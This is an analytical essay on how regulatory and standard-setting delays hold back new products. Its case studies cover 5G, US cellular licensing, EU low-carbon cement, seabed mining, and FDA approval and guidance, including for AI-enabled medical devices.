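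3GPP agreed to the plan at a meeting in Dubrovnik the following month. Qualcomm (2017), which helped lead the campaign, called the meeting a critical milestone. More than 40 companies supported the plan, which brought the timetable forward by about six months and aimed for deployments in 2019, according to 5G Technology World's *40-company coalition agrees to accelerate 3GPP 5G NR specs for 2019 deployments*. The committee finished this part in December 2017 (Frumusanu, 2017, *3GPP Completes First 5G NR Specification For Release 15*). The companies still had some disagreements about 5G after ten months, but they had picked out the part they needed to start selling and left the rest for later.

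Verizon, an American operator, went ahead with a private specification. It had set up its own 5G forum in 2015 with suppliers including Ericsson, Qualcomm, Intel and Samsung. It also said it was working on a harmonised specification with KT, the Korean operator sponsoring the 2018 Winter Olympics. On 1 October 2018 Verizon launched what it called the world's first commercial 5G service, which provided home internet in Houston, Indianapolis, Los Angeles and Sacramento.

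Converge Digest's *Verizon 5G Home to launch on Oct 1* (2018) reports that Verizon used a private specification because it did not want to wait for manufacturers to build the 3GPP standard into network equipment, chips and devices. The first part of the standard was more than nine months old by the launch, so most of the wait Verizon avoided was for hardware. Home internet also suits a private specification because one operator can choose the equipment at both ends of the link.

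Verizon's own specification gave it an early start in four cities, but it wanted standard equipment for a national business. It soon decided not to build any more locations with its private equipment and to wait for 3GPP equipment before expanding, as IEEE ComSoc's *SCWS Americas* reported. RCR Wireless News' *5G Home fixed wireless service relaunching in second-half of 2019* (2019) reported that the company planned to relaunch the service about a year after it began.

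### American cellular telephones: a licensing delay

Cellular telephone service had the longest and most expensive delay among these cases, and the cause was different. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) estimated that the delay cost American consumers close to 100 billion dollars. According to Hausman, the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but service did not begin in the United States until 1983.

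The estimate treats an unavailable product as if its price were so high that nobody would buy it. Economists call the lowest such price the virtual price. When the product goes on sale for less, each buyer gains the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they actually pay. The sum of these gains is the consumer surplus, which consumers lose in each year of delay.

To work out willingness to pay, Hausman studied prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. A price 1 percent higher went with about 0.51 percent fewer subscribers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly consumer surplus is:

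consumer surplus = yearly spending / (2 × price elasticity)

With a price elasticity of 0.51 (ignoring the minus sign) and subscriber spending of about 24 billion dollars a year, the formula gives 24 / (2 × 0.51), or roughly 23.5 billion. Hausman calculates 24.2 billion and treats it as a lower bound. A curved demand line, which allows for some people who would pay very high prices, gives 49.8 billion, with a large standard error of 22.6 billion.

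Hausman then asked how much consumers lost in 1983 alone because cellular service had not started ten years earlier. The answer depends on how good and cheap the early service would have been.

| Assumption about service in 1983 | Consumer loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, with fewer subscribers as a result | $33.5 billion |
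| Price 50 percent higher, and demand half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

Even the last row may overstate demand for the technology of 1983, since it still assumes half the demand of a market that had grown for a decade. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had earlier estimated the total loss from a ten-year delay at about 85 billion dollars, a figure Hausman cites. These estimates measure consumers' losses. They leave out companies' lost profits, and they don't subtract any benefit that came from the competition the FCC eventually introduced.

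Hausman blames the entire seven-to-ten-year delay on the FCC's indecision and its licensing procedure. AT&T, which had invented the technology, argued that each city should have a single provider. Its potential competitors wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out. The FCC changed its mind more than once before deciding in the early 1980s to allow two networks per city. It gave one licence to the local telephone company and at first planned to award the other through hearings. When the hearings seemed likely to get stuck in legal disputes, it encouraged the applicants to form partnerships, and it later used lotteries in smaller markets. In most cities the telephone company's network opened a year or two before its competitor's. In Boston and Washington, regulators made the first network wait until the second was ready.

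The 100 billion dollars is an estimate of what waiting for legal permission can cost. It would be a mistake to cite it as the cost of slow standard-setting, because none of the delay came from agreeing on a technical standard, and Hausman assigns no share of the cost to standards. The technology was ready, since companies in Japan and Scandinavia were already offering cellular service with equipment invented at AT&T's Bell Labs. Hausman thinks the FCC might have taken even longer to decide if those foreign services had not put pressure on it.

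## Cement and seabed mining: products barred until a rule is written

European cement and deep-sea mining are the strongest cases for the idea that slow rule-making can act as a moratorium. In both, the law makes permission depend on a document that an international committee has to write, whereas American cellular operators were waiting for a licence rather than a technical standard.

When the law bars a product until a rule is written, the product's opponents gain from every year without agreement. They gain less if the law allows another route to approval or if a company can get permission from another country.

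| | Low-carbon cement in the EU | Mining the international seabed |
|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Sale of established cements, and limited use of new ones | Exploration, but not commercial mining |
| Was the document late? | Yes, the main standard dates from 2011 | Yes, the first deadline passed in 2023 |
| Was the product late? | Yes for EU-wide sale, though other obstacles contributed | Probably in recent years, but perhaps not before |
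| Who could go ahead anyway? | Makers of established cements, and firms that obtained a separate assessment | Nobody so far, though companies have applied for American permits |
| How did the wait end? | It continues, but a way round opened for some cements in December 2025 | It continues, with an American decision expected in December 2026 |

### How a new cement reaches the European market

Cement is the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete. Almost all of it contains Portland clinker, which manufacturers make by heating limestone and clay to about 1,450°C. The limestone gives off carbon dioxide as it breaks down, so switching to a cleaner fuel removes only part of the emissions. In *Cement It Better*, a report for a network of environmental groups, Ranganathan (2026) puts the limestone's share at about 60 percent. Low-carbon cements replace some or all of the clinker with other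 materials, such as slag, calcined clay or ground-up old concrete.

Under the EU's Construction Products Regulation, a cement normally gets its CE mark, the label that opens the whole EU market, in three steps:

1. CEN's cement committee, TC 51, writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites it.
2. The manufacturer tests its cement by the methods in the standard, declares the results and applies the CE mark.
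3. EU countries must then admit the cement for any use where the declared results meet their requirements.

In many other industries, a manufacturer can ignore the harmonised standard and show directly that its product meets the law, but construction law does not allow this. If no harmonised standard covers a cement, the manufacturer must obtain a separate European assessment or meet each country's rules separately.

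The main cement standard, EN 197-1, lists 27 recipes, with upper and lower limits for each ingredient. A cement that contains an unlisted ingredient, or a listed one outside those limits, does not qualify even if it is just as strong and durable. A performance-based standard would instead specify the results a cement must achieve and leave the recipe to the manufacturer.

The European Commission's *Conclusions and recommendations from the Workstream 6 on Low-carbon cements* (2024) explains that the Commission's original request can also exclude a product. CEN has published EN 197-6, a standard for cements that contain recycled concrete, but the original request does not cover these cements. The Commission therefore cannot cite the standard, and following it does not lead to a CE mark.

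Even a CE mark does not guarantee customers. Builders buy concrete, and each country adapts the European concrete standard, EN 206, to its own conditions. Building codes and public contracts refer to the national version. A new cement may therefore need approval from one national committee after another before engineers can readily specify it.

The law denies manufacturers of alternative cements automatic access to 27 countries, which is a serious obstacle to selling a cheap bulk product, but it does not prohibit every sale. Ranganathan's claim that they "cannot place their products in the single market" is therefore too strong. The same report mentions low-carbon materials in the athletes' village for the 2024 Paris Olympics and in tunnels for the Paris metro.

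### Why the cement standard stalled

The current EN 197-1 dates from 2011. The Construction Products Regulation took full effect in 2013 and required manufacturers to declare how a product performs, whereas the old law had required them to declare that it conformed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Harmonized standards under CPR* (2023), a presentation to standards committees, the committees did not rewrite their standards to match this change. The Commission was still relying on requests from the 1990s.

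In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission then became much stricter about which drafts it would cite, and Ranganathan blames the ruling for a standstill in construction standards. Commission officials reported in the same presentation that by June 2023 they had cited one construction standard since 2020 and rejected 140.

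The Commission sought to remedy this by reviewing the requests themselves. There were more than 30, and over 800 legal and technical documents depended on them, so the Commission asked EU countries which of 34 product families should come first. Cement ranked fifth, behind precast concrete, structural metal, reinforcing steel, and doors and windows.

CEN's committees had already agreed on the standards that the Commission rejected. Much of the delay therefore came from the legal check that follows consensus, so cement is weaker evidence about slow consensus than a decade of delay suggests. The backlog also held up only new cements, and manufacturers could keep selling the 27 established ones under the 2011 standard.

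### The way round, and what it costs

A manufacturer whose cement isn't covered by any harmonised standard can bypass CEN by applying for a European Technical Assessment. The manufacturer applies to one of the assessment bodies appointed by EU countries. If there is no agreed way to test the cement, the bodies' joint organisation writes one, called a European Assessment Document. Once the Commission has cited that document, an assessment body can evaluate the cement and the manufacturer can apply the CE mark.

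Manufacturers told the European Commission's working group that this route generally takes longer, costs more and often leads to only limited sales. The group does not estimate the cost. Development is expensive even before assessment fees. S&P Global's *Europe's construction sector faces systemic barriers to innovation, study finds* (2026) reports that a single pilot batch of an advanced construction material costs between 50,000 and 250,000 euros, based on 20 interviews by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Large cement companies can afford this more easily than start-ups.

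The route became more useful in December 2025, when the Commission cited an assessment document for several kinds of blended cement. S&P Global (2025) reported that the document allowed Ecocem, a low-carbon cement company, to seek a CE mark for a product called ACT. Ecocem says ACT cuts emissions by up to 70 percent compared with traditional European cements. The company had invested without waiting for the document, and was already building a 50-million-euro production line in Dunkirk, due to start commercial operation in late 2026. It still had to persuade national committees to admit ACT to their concrete standards.

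### Whether the incumbents wanted the delay

In February 2025 the Commission drafted a new request for CEN to update the EN 197 standard and write a separate performance-based standard for alkali-activated cements. These cements contain little or no clinker and harden through a reaction between an alkaline chemical and materials such as slag. The April version asked only for a technical report on alkali-activated cements, which would not lead to a CE mark.

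ECOS's *Joint Letter on the Draft Standardisation Request for cement* (2025), with 19 signatories, said that TC 51 had refused to write standards for several types of cement because it considered the technology immature. The letter blamed pressure from Portland cement producers, who it said dominate CEN. Ranganathan argues more generally that clinker producers largely set the standards and have little reason to admit products that use less clinker.

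Cembureau, the producers' association, says instead in *Harmonised cement standards for the single market* that the blocked revision harmed its members by delaying their own lower-carbon cements. They resorted to publishing the new recipes as EN 197-5, which lacks the legal benefits of a harmonised standard. Cembureau maintains that CEN represents all interested parties, and wants it to remain the only body that writes harmonised standards.

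Both accounts could be true. The large producers lost sales while the Commission would not cite their new recipes, so they had good reason to want the revision finished, but much less reason to want it to cover a rival's clinker-free cement. The letter is evidence that the committee objected and the request then shrank, but not that the committee's technical doubts were a pretext. Engineers need to know that concrete will last for decades, and the Commission's own working group could not agree on how quickly to move to performance-based standards.

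On the other hand, alkali-activated cements are more than 50 years old. Britain has had a specification for them since 2016, and the United States has had a performance-based cement standard since 1992. Courts have dealt with clearer examples of companies using standards against competitors.

The association, now called Cement Europe, reports that the Commission has since issued the request and that TC 51 is revising EN 197-1. The new version will incorporate EN 197-5 and EN 197-6 and introduce some performance-based rules. Ranganathan expects it to exclude alkali-activated cements and many other alternatives. The draft request set CEN's deadline some time after mid-2027, so the replacement is likely to come at least 16 years after the current edition.

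### How much the missing standard mattered

The United States and Britain have more flexible standards. Ranganathan reports that companies tend to develop radically new cements in the United States first, and that record numbers of British contractors use clinker substitutes. This suggests that European rules did hold such products back. But worldwide, the average share of clinker in cement rose from 66 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2022, so flexible standards in some countries have not been enough to displace clinker. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees also cited low profit margins, scarce testing facilities and risk-averse customers as obstacles.

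The environmental harm could still be large. EU cement plants emitted 94 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023. Replacing 5 percent of that production with cements that emit 70 percent less would have cut emissions by about 3.3 million tonnes a year (94 × 0.05 × 0.7).

### The unfinished seabed mining code

Lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules, rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Most of this area is outside any country's waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the international seabed the common heritage of humankind and gives the International Seabed Authority (ISA) control over mining there.

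The ISA adopted rules for exploration in 2000, 2010 and 2012, one set for each type of mineral deposit. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 but has not finished them, and has not authorised anyone to mine. The press release's title suggests that campaigners already regard the wait as a moratorium.

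The ISA's 36-member Council must adopt the mining rules by consensus, which the Convention defines as the absence of formal objection. This is much stricter than the ISO/IEC rule, which gives objectors no veto. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or precautionary pause, among them Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Countries that mine the same metals on land could also lose income from seabed mining, and the Council reserves some seats for major exporters of those metals.

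Members can cause delay without openly obstructing the talks, by continuing to add to what the ISA must finish first. In July 2026 African countries wanted standards for inspections and remote monitoring in place before the first mining application. The Netherlands proposed adding a standard on who really controls a mining contractor, and Germany wanted still more standards. China replied that the list should not grow indefinitely. Some of the proposed standards also depend on knowledge that scientists don't yet have. Members want limits on environmental harm, for example, but Brazil warned that there was too little information to set some of them.

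These may all be sensible precautions for an industry that has never operated. Uncertainty about the deep sea both makes the rules hard to write and gives countries a reason to oppose mining, so it is difficult to tell how much of the delay is deliberate.

The wait for mining rules also seems to have slowed exploration. The head of the ISA's expert commission reported that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the lack of rules. Contractors have an interest in blaming the regulator, and low metal prices or a shortage of investors could have had the same effect. Still, this is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that a missing rule can slow research as well as sales.

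### A deadline that did not open the gate

The drafters of the seabed regime foresaw a deadlock over the rules. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the Convention's mining provisions, a country whose company intends to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while a mining application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application based on the Convention's general principles.

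Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked this clause in June 2021. It sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm that hopes to mine nodules. The two years ran out in July 2023 without any rules. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Council would have to approve an application or only consider it, but nobody tested the question. In October 2026, The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported that no company had yet applied to the ISA to mine. This may be because a company relying on the clause would have had to invest without knowing its royalties or environmental limits.

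The Council then aimed to finish in 2025. It completed a second reading of the draft that year, but IISD's *ISA council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* described the text as still heavily bracketed, meaning members had not agreed on much of the wording. The ISA gave assurances that it would finish by the end of 2026, but it will miss that date too. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), members have yet to settle how to share the profits, or whether the rules cover only nodules or other deposits too. The talks resume in March 2027.

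### The American way round

The United States has never joined the Convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. TMC's American subsidiary applied to NOAA that year for many of the areas that its sister companies were exploring under ISA contracts.

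The Act had been largely dormant for 45 years. If nodules had been an attractive investment, companies could have tried the American route much earlier, although other countries would have raised the same legal objections. For most of that period, then, the lack of an ISA code probably did not prevent mining. TMC's decision to turn to NOAA suggests that the lack of a code has now become an obstacle for at least one company.

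Other companies have followed TMC. Companies now hold or seek US rights to an area about half the size of the one the ISA has designated for mining activities in the main Pacific zone, counting a few older American claims. Most of the applications arrived within a year and a half, while the ISA has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap seabed the ISA has reserved for developing countries.

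TMC has kept its place at the ISA as well. When the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries were breaking their contracts, two of them took the dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It was the Chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July 2026 the Chamber let the inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the companies' right to a fair procedure. The same month, the ISA's Council gave the subsidiary that Nauru sponsors another five years to explore.

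Nobody has started commercial mining under either system. NOAA has certified TMC's exploration application, a step towards a licence, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced. TMC expects NOAA to decide on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

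American law can also delay mining. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that the government awarded its first exploration leases in US waters in November, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. By the end of the month, a federal court had halted the government's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). High-seas permits go through a separate process, so the ruling may not affect TMC's application.

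### Why one gate is easier to get round

Both waits held products back, but the cement rules let established, high-carbon cements stay on sale while keeping many cleaner ones out. A legal restriction that covers only new products protects those already on the market, even if the new ones are better for the public. No company was already mining the seabed, so the lack of a mining code stopped all prospective miners equally, although it spared mines on land some competition.

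The two products also differ in what a company gains by going to another country. Cement is heavy and cheap, so little of it travels far. The EU imports and exports around 10 million tonnes a year, compared with production of about 180 million. A firm that cannot get a CE mark can build a plant in the United States and sell to Americans, but it still cannot sell that cement for use in European buildings. The EU's rules therefore remain effective inside the EU, but they risk driving new producers away.

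Metals are valuable enough to ship anywhere, and TMC wants to collect the same nodules whichever authority gives it permission. No other country is known to accept applications to mine in international waters without the ISA, but a company needs permission from only one country. Frontier AI is closer to metals than to cement in this respect, since a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others.

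Countries can make this kind of exit less attractive by refusing to deal with anyone who uses it. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, urged ISA members to stop their citizens and companies from taking part in unauthorised mining, and suggested a blacklist. An American permit would be worth much less if companies in the ISA's 172 member states refused to ship, refine or buy the metal. In July 2026, however, the members could not even agree to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of mining without the ISA's permission.

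## FDA guidance: whether a missing document keeps products off the market

A missing guidance document doesn't by itself keep a product off the US market. A new heart valve needs FDA approval, but the agency can grant it even if it has never published guidance on heart valves. A European cement maker, by contrast, cannot apply the CE mark until somebody has published a standard or assessment document that covers its cement. Missing guidance can still make FDA approval slower, more expensive or harder to predict, and at least once the FDA refused to decide without a settled policy.

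### How guidance works where the law already requires approval

Under laws passed by Congress, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. A new medical device must also pass a review unless a regulation exempts it, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally just register their factory. For a Class II device, the company usually files a "510(k)", in which it argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval, for which the company must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness, typically from a clinical trial.

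Drug companies know roughly what evidence the FDA wants because three phases of randomised trials are the norm. The rules for devices are much looser, since nobody could test a pacemaker and a breast implant in the same way. A company with a new kind of device may have to guess what will satisfy the reviewers. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, reports that the FDA and the applicant typically go through at least two rounds of requests and replies. In an extreme case Stern retells, Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

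Guidance reduces guesswork by listing the tests and data reviewers expect. A company may offer different evidence, but it then has to persuade reviewers that its approach is good enough.

### The cost of going first

The final version of Stern's study of these delays, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), covers 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA later approved. They fall into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow categories for devices with the same design and function. Stern compared the first device in each code, the pioneer, with the first one submitted after the FDA approved the pioneer. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review, after adjustments for the company, the medical specialty, the year and other differences.

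Stern found the opposite for drugs, where later entrants waited slightly longer. Among devices, the penalty fell almost entirely on the first entrant, and entry order made no clear difference among the rest.

Stern used heart devices to test whether reviews take longer because the technology is unfamiliar. The FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a modified version of a device it knows well. For example, it had been approving implantable defibrillators since the 1980s when it created new codes for some later designs in the 1990s. Being first in a new code still added five to seven months after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved a device with the same basic function. Novelty of function added no measurable delay. This suggests that much of the delay comes from working out how to judge an application rather than how the device functions.

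A delay of 7.2 months is expensive but well short of a moratorium. Stern estimates that tying up money for the extra months adds up to about 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. After the delay, the average pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years.

Small firms seem less willing to go first. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of later entrants, depending on the definition of a small firm. The difference is only suggestive, because it was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level and under two of Stern's three definitions. Small firms might also avoid going first for other reasons, such as the cost of teaching doctors to use an unfamiliar device.

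### What happened after the FDA published guidance

Stern also looked at four guidance documents on heart devices from 2008 to 2010. In each case, the FDA had already approved several devices of that kind without guidance.

| Device | Average approval time before guidance | Average approval time after guidance | Applications in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
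| Other stents inside blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Catheters for treating abnormal heart rhythms | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

These are raw averages. To account for other changes, Stern matched each of the 64 applications with two similar ones for devices that never received guidance. In the most cautious estimate, guidance cut approval time by 6.1 months, or 41 percent.

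That is a large effect from a small sample. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, and the FDA did not choose the four subjects at random. It may have written guidance when its reviewers had become comfortable with a device, in which case approvals would have sped up anyway. The data also include only approved devices, so slow applications still under review would be missing from the later group. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 to avoid this problem, but the guidance came later. The measured time also starts only when a company applies, so if companies spent longer preparing their applications to match the guidance, the total time saved would be smaller.

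The stent guidance also casts doubt on the idea that companies need a finished document. FDA's *Coronary Drug-Eluting Stents* (March 2008) is labeled "Draft — Not for Implementation". Approval times for these stents fell by more than in any of the other three groups, although the ranking means little with nine applications. A draft can apparently give companies most of what they need, as the second draft of 802.11n did for makers of Wi-Fi equipment. The FDA had also approved four of the stents before it published any guidance on them, so the lack of a document had not kept them off the market.

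FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that Stern's main recommendation is to release guidance on specific products sooner. If the estimate is right, earlier guidance would save companies months rather than years.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed the approval requirement

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the FDA changes the requirement itself. On 12 occasions, the agency moved an established type of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which replaced premarket approval with the easier 510(k) route. In one survey of manufacturers, the average cost was $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k). Rogers compared each reclassified type with several groups of similar devices whose class had not changed.

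Patents and submissions of new devices both rose by at least 140 percent, and by more than 300 percent in some comparisons. Before the change, a typical device type attracted a completely new firm about once every ten years. Afterwards, the rate was roughly seven times higher. Firms with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions by about 850 percent, though from a very low base, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced firms.

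Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Some companies probably had products ready, or already on sale in Europe, but had not thought it worth taking them through the harder American process. The rise in patents suggests that the requirement had also discouraged research. Stern's and Rogers's results are in different units, so nobody can say exactly how much more the requirement matters than the guidance. But a few months' extra review is unlikely to have kept new firms out of a market for a decade.

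Rogers's results on innovation are fairly stable across versions of the paper, but the results on prices are less so. An earlier version, Rogers (2023), put the increase in patents and submissions at about 200 percent. It also reported a 40 percent fall in the price of medical procedures after devices moved from Class III to Class II. In the 2025 version, which uses different insurance data, prices didn't fall after those moves, but they fell by 32 percent when devices moved from Class II to Class I.

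It is uncertain whether the easier route harmed patients. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after devices moved to Class II, but the study's preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. The FDA also chose older devices whose risks it thought it understood, so the results may not hold for new technologies, for which the longer wait may be justified. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the FDA's device chief said that the United States had approved some high-risk devices, including newer drug-coated stents, three to five years after Europe. Grennan and Town compared the two systems in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* and estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best available trade-off, while Europe could benefit from more testing.

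A missing document can even make approval easier. When Congress created the device classes in 1976, it let some Class III devices that resembled older ones use the 510(k) route until the FDA issued a regulation requiring full premarket approval. GAO found that more than 30 years later, the FDA had not issued all of these regulations. Metal-on-metal hip implants reached patients this way, and manufacturers later recalled several of them. The FDA did not require premarket approval for these implants until 2016.

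### Four products and the documents they waited for

Averages give little information about why any one product was late. Four histories, two involving food and two involving medicine, more clearly distinguish the effect of the missing document from that of the approval requirement.

| | Omnitrope | Food from cloned animals | Genetically engineered salmon | AI-enabled medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
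| What was allowed meanwhile? | No sale in the US | Sale was legal, but the FDA asked producers to hold back | No sale in or import into the US | Sale of any device the FDA had authorised |
| Was the document late? | The FDA never settled the general policy it said it lacked | Yes, it took six and a half years | Yes, it came three years after approval | Yes, the broadest draft followed more than 1,000 authorisations |
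| Was the product late? | Yes, by about 21 months | Probably, though few producers had much to sell | Yes, by more than three years after a 20-year approval process | Mostly not, except perhaps devices that keep learning |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | Makers of approved growth hormones | Any producer willing to ignore the request | Nobody in the US, but the company could sell in Canada | Any company that obtained authorisation |
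| How did the wait end? | A court ordered a decision in 2006 | The FDA published its risk assessment in 2008 | The FDA lifted the import bar in 2019 | Companies did not wait |

### Omnitrope: an agency that would not decide

Omnitrope is a human growth hormone made by Sandoz, then part of the Swiss company Novartis. It has the same active ingredient as Pfizer's Genotropin. Copies of simple chemical drugs were routine by then, but growth hormone is a protein, and the FDA had no general policy on copies of protein drugs.

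Sandoz applied for approval of Omnitrope in July 2003. According to MM+M, a trade magazine, the FDA completed its review in August 2004 but told the company it could not decide because of unresolved scientific and legal questions about copied proteins. BioWorld reported that the agency had found no deficiencies in the application. Pfizer, the biotechnology company Genentech and the industry's trade association had filed petitions on the issue, and the FDA's eventual reply shows that Pfizer disputed the evidence for Omnitrope specifically.

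Sandoz sued in September 2005, relying on a law that gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application. The government replied that its review deadlines were merely "aspirational", according to BioCentury's *Digging in heels on Omnitrope* (2006). On 10 April 2006, Judge Urbina ruled for the company in *Sandoz, Inc. v. Leavitt* (2006). The court held that the FDA could not refuse to decide merely because it had no policy, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Court Says Agency Must Decide on Generic HGH* (2006). Pink Sheet's *FDA Not Following Up On Follow-On, Sandoz Says* (2006) reported that the judge set no deadline for the decision, but the FDA approved Omnitrope at the end of May.

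The missing policy caused most of this delay. The agency had finished its review 21 months earlier, and it approved the drug within two months of losing in court, still without a general policy. Australia had approved Omnitrope in 2004. Patients could still get several other growth hormones, but they and their insurers lost a cheaper option, since Sandoz planned to charge about 25 percent less than Pfizer.

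The ruling has limits. A lawyer quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive pointed out that courts had declined to intervene when the FDA was late because it lacked resources. The ruling also didn't help most other copied proteins, which come under a different law. A shorter approval route for those products "would require new legislation", according to the FDA, quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology.

Congress passed that legislation in 2010. The FDA approved the first product under it, another Sandoz drug, in March 2015, the month before it finalised its main scientific guidance. The first approval therefore did not depend on final guidance, although the shorter route had been closed to copied proteins for years until the law passed.

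### Cloned animals: a voluntary wait

Food from cloned animals is the closest of the four cases to a true de facto moratorium, because no law required producers to wait. American law required no approval for ordinary meat or milk, and no statute treated clones differently. In July 2001, the FDA asked producers to keep food from clones and their offspring off the market while it studied the risks.

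The study took much longer than the request suggested. The FDA published a draft summary in 2003, a full draft risk assessment in December 2006 and the final version in January 2008. The agency concluded that food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats, and from the offspring of any clone, was as safe as ordinary food. It had too little information to say the same about cloned sheep.

Producers appear to have largely respected the request, but they gave up little by doing so. Only a few hundred clones existed in the country by 2008, and each cost many thousands of dollars, so farmers wanted them for breeding rather than for meat. The request to hold back offspring was more of a burden, since the business existed to sell ordinary-looking calves and piglets from exceptional parents. It was also almost impossible to enforce. In September 2008, American officials acknowledged that food from clones'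 offspring might already have entered the supply.

The missing risk assessment explains the official wait, but it probably doesn't fully explain why food companies held back, since they had their own reasons to be cautious. Dean Foods, then the largest American dairy company, said in 2007 that it would not sell milk from clones, even though the FDA's draft assessment had found it safe. When the FDA ended its request in 2008, the Department of Agriculture asked producers to keep the clones themselves out of the food supply for a further, open-ended period.

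### Salmon: approved, then barred

AquaBounty's salmon carries a growth-hormone gene from another species of salmon, which lets it reach market size in about half the usual time. The company opened its file with the FDA in 1995. The agency did not publish final guidance on how it would regulate genetically engineered animals until January 2009. Within a month, it approved the first such animal, a goat that produces a drug in its milk.

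The salmon took nearly seven more years to be approved. An advisory committee discussed it in 2010, the FDA published a draft environmental assessment in 2012, and the agency approved the salmon in November 2015. The lack of guidance may have slowed the early years, although AquaBounty was still gathering data for much of that time. It cannot account for the years after 2009, and the approval process and the controversy around it were the larger obstacle.

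In December 2015, Congress told the FDA to keep the approved salmon off the market until it had published final labelling guidelines. Lisa Murkowski, a senator from Alaska, where the fishing industry sells wild salmon, had pressed for the measure. The FDA had issued only draft guidance, so the fish stayed off the market entirely. The agency could enforce the ban by stopping imports, because the approval covered only fish raised in Panama from Canadian eggs.

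The import ban became harder to lift in 2016, when Congress gave responsibility for labelling genetically engineered food to the Department of Agriculture. The FDA concluded that it could no longer write the guidelines it was supposed to wait for before lifting the ban. The department finished its own labelling rule in December 2018, and in March 2019 the FDA decided that this rule was enough and lifted the ban.

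The FDA spent none of those three years checking whether the fish was safe to eat. AquaBounty bought a farm in Indiana in 2017 but could not import its engineered salmon eggs, so it raised ordinary salmon there. Meanwhile, it sold the engineered fish in Canada, which had approved it in 2016.

### AI-enabled medical devices: authorised before the guidance

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices goes back to 1995. Many of these devices analyse medical images, for example by flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan so that a specialist looks at it sooner. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 by January 2025, when it published its first comprehensive draft guidance on what companies should submit for such devices and how they should manage them after launch. The list passed 1,200 in July 2025, while the guidance was still a draft.

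The 510(k) route explains most of this. Nearly all the devices on the list reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The company and the reviewer can use the earlier device as a model, so they have less need for a general guidance document. Reliance on this route also means that a large number of authorisations is not evidence that many devices went through thorough clinical trials.

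Guidance mattered more for software that changes after it goes on sale. A company normally needs a new review for a significant change, which is awkward if it wants to keep retraining a model. In 2019, the FDA observed that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use, and it proposed letting companies submit a plan for future changes with the original application. Congress explicitly authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on them two years later. The slow guidance may have encouraged companies to keep building devices with locked algorithms.

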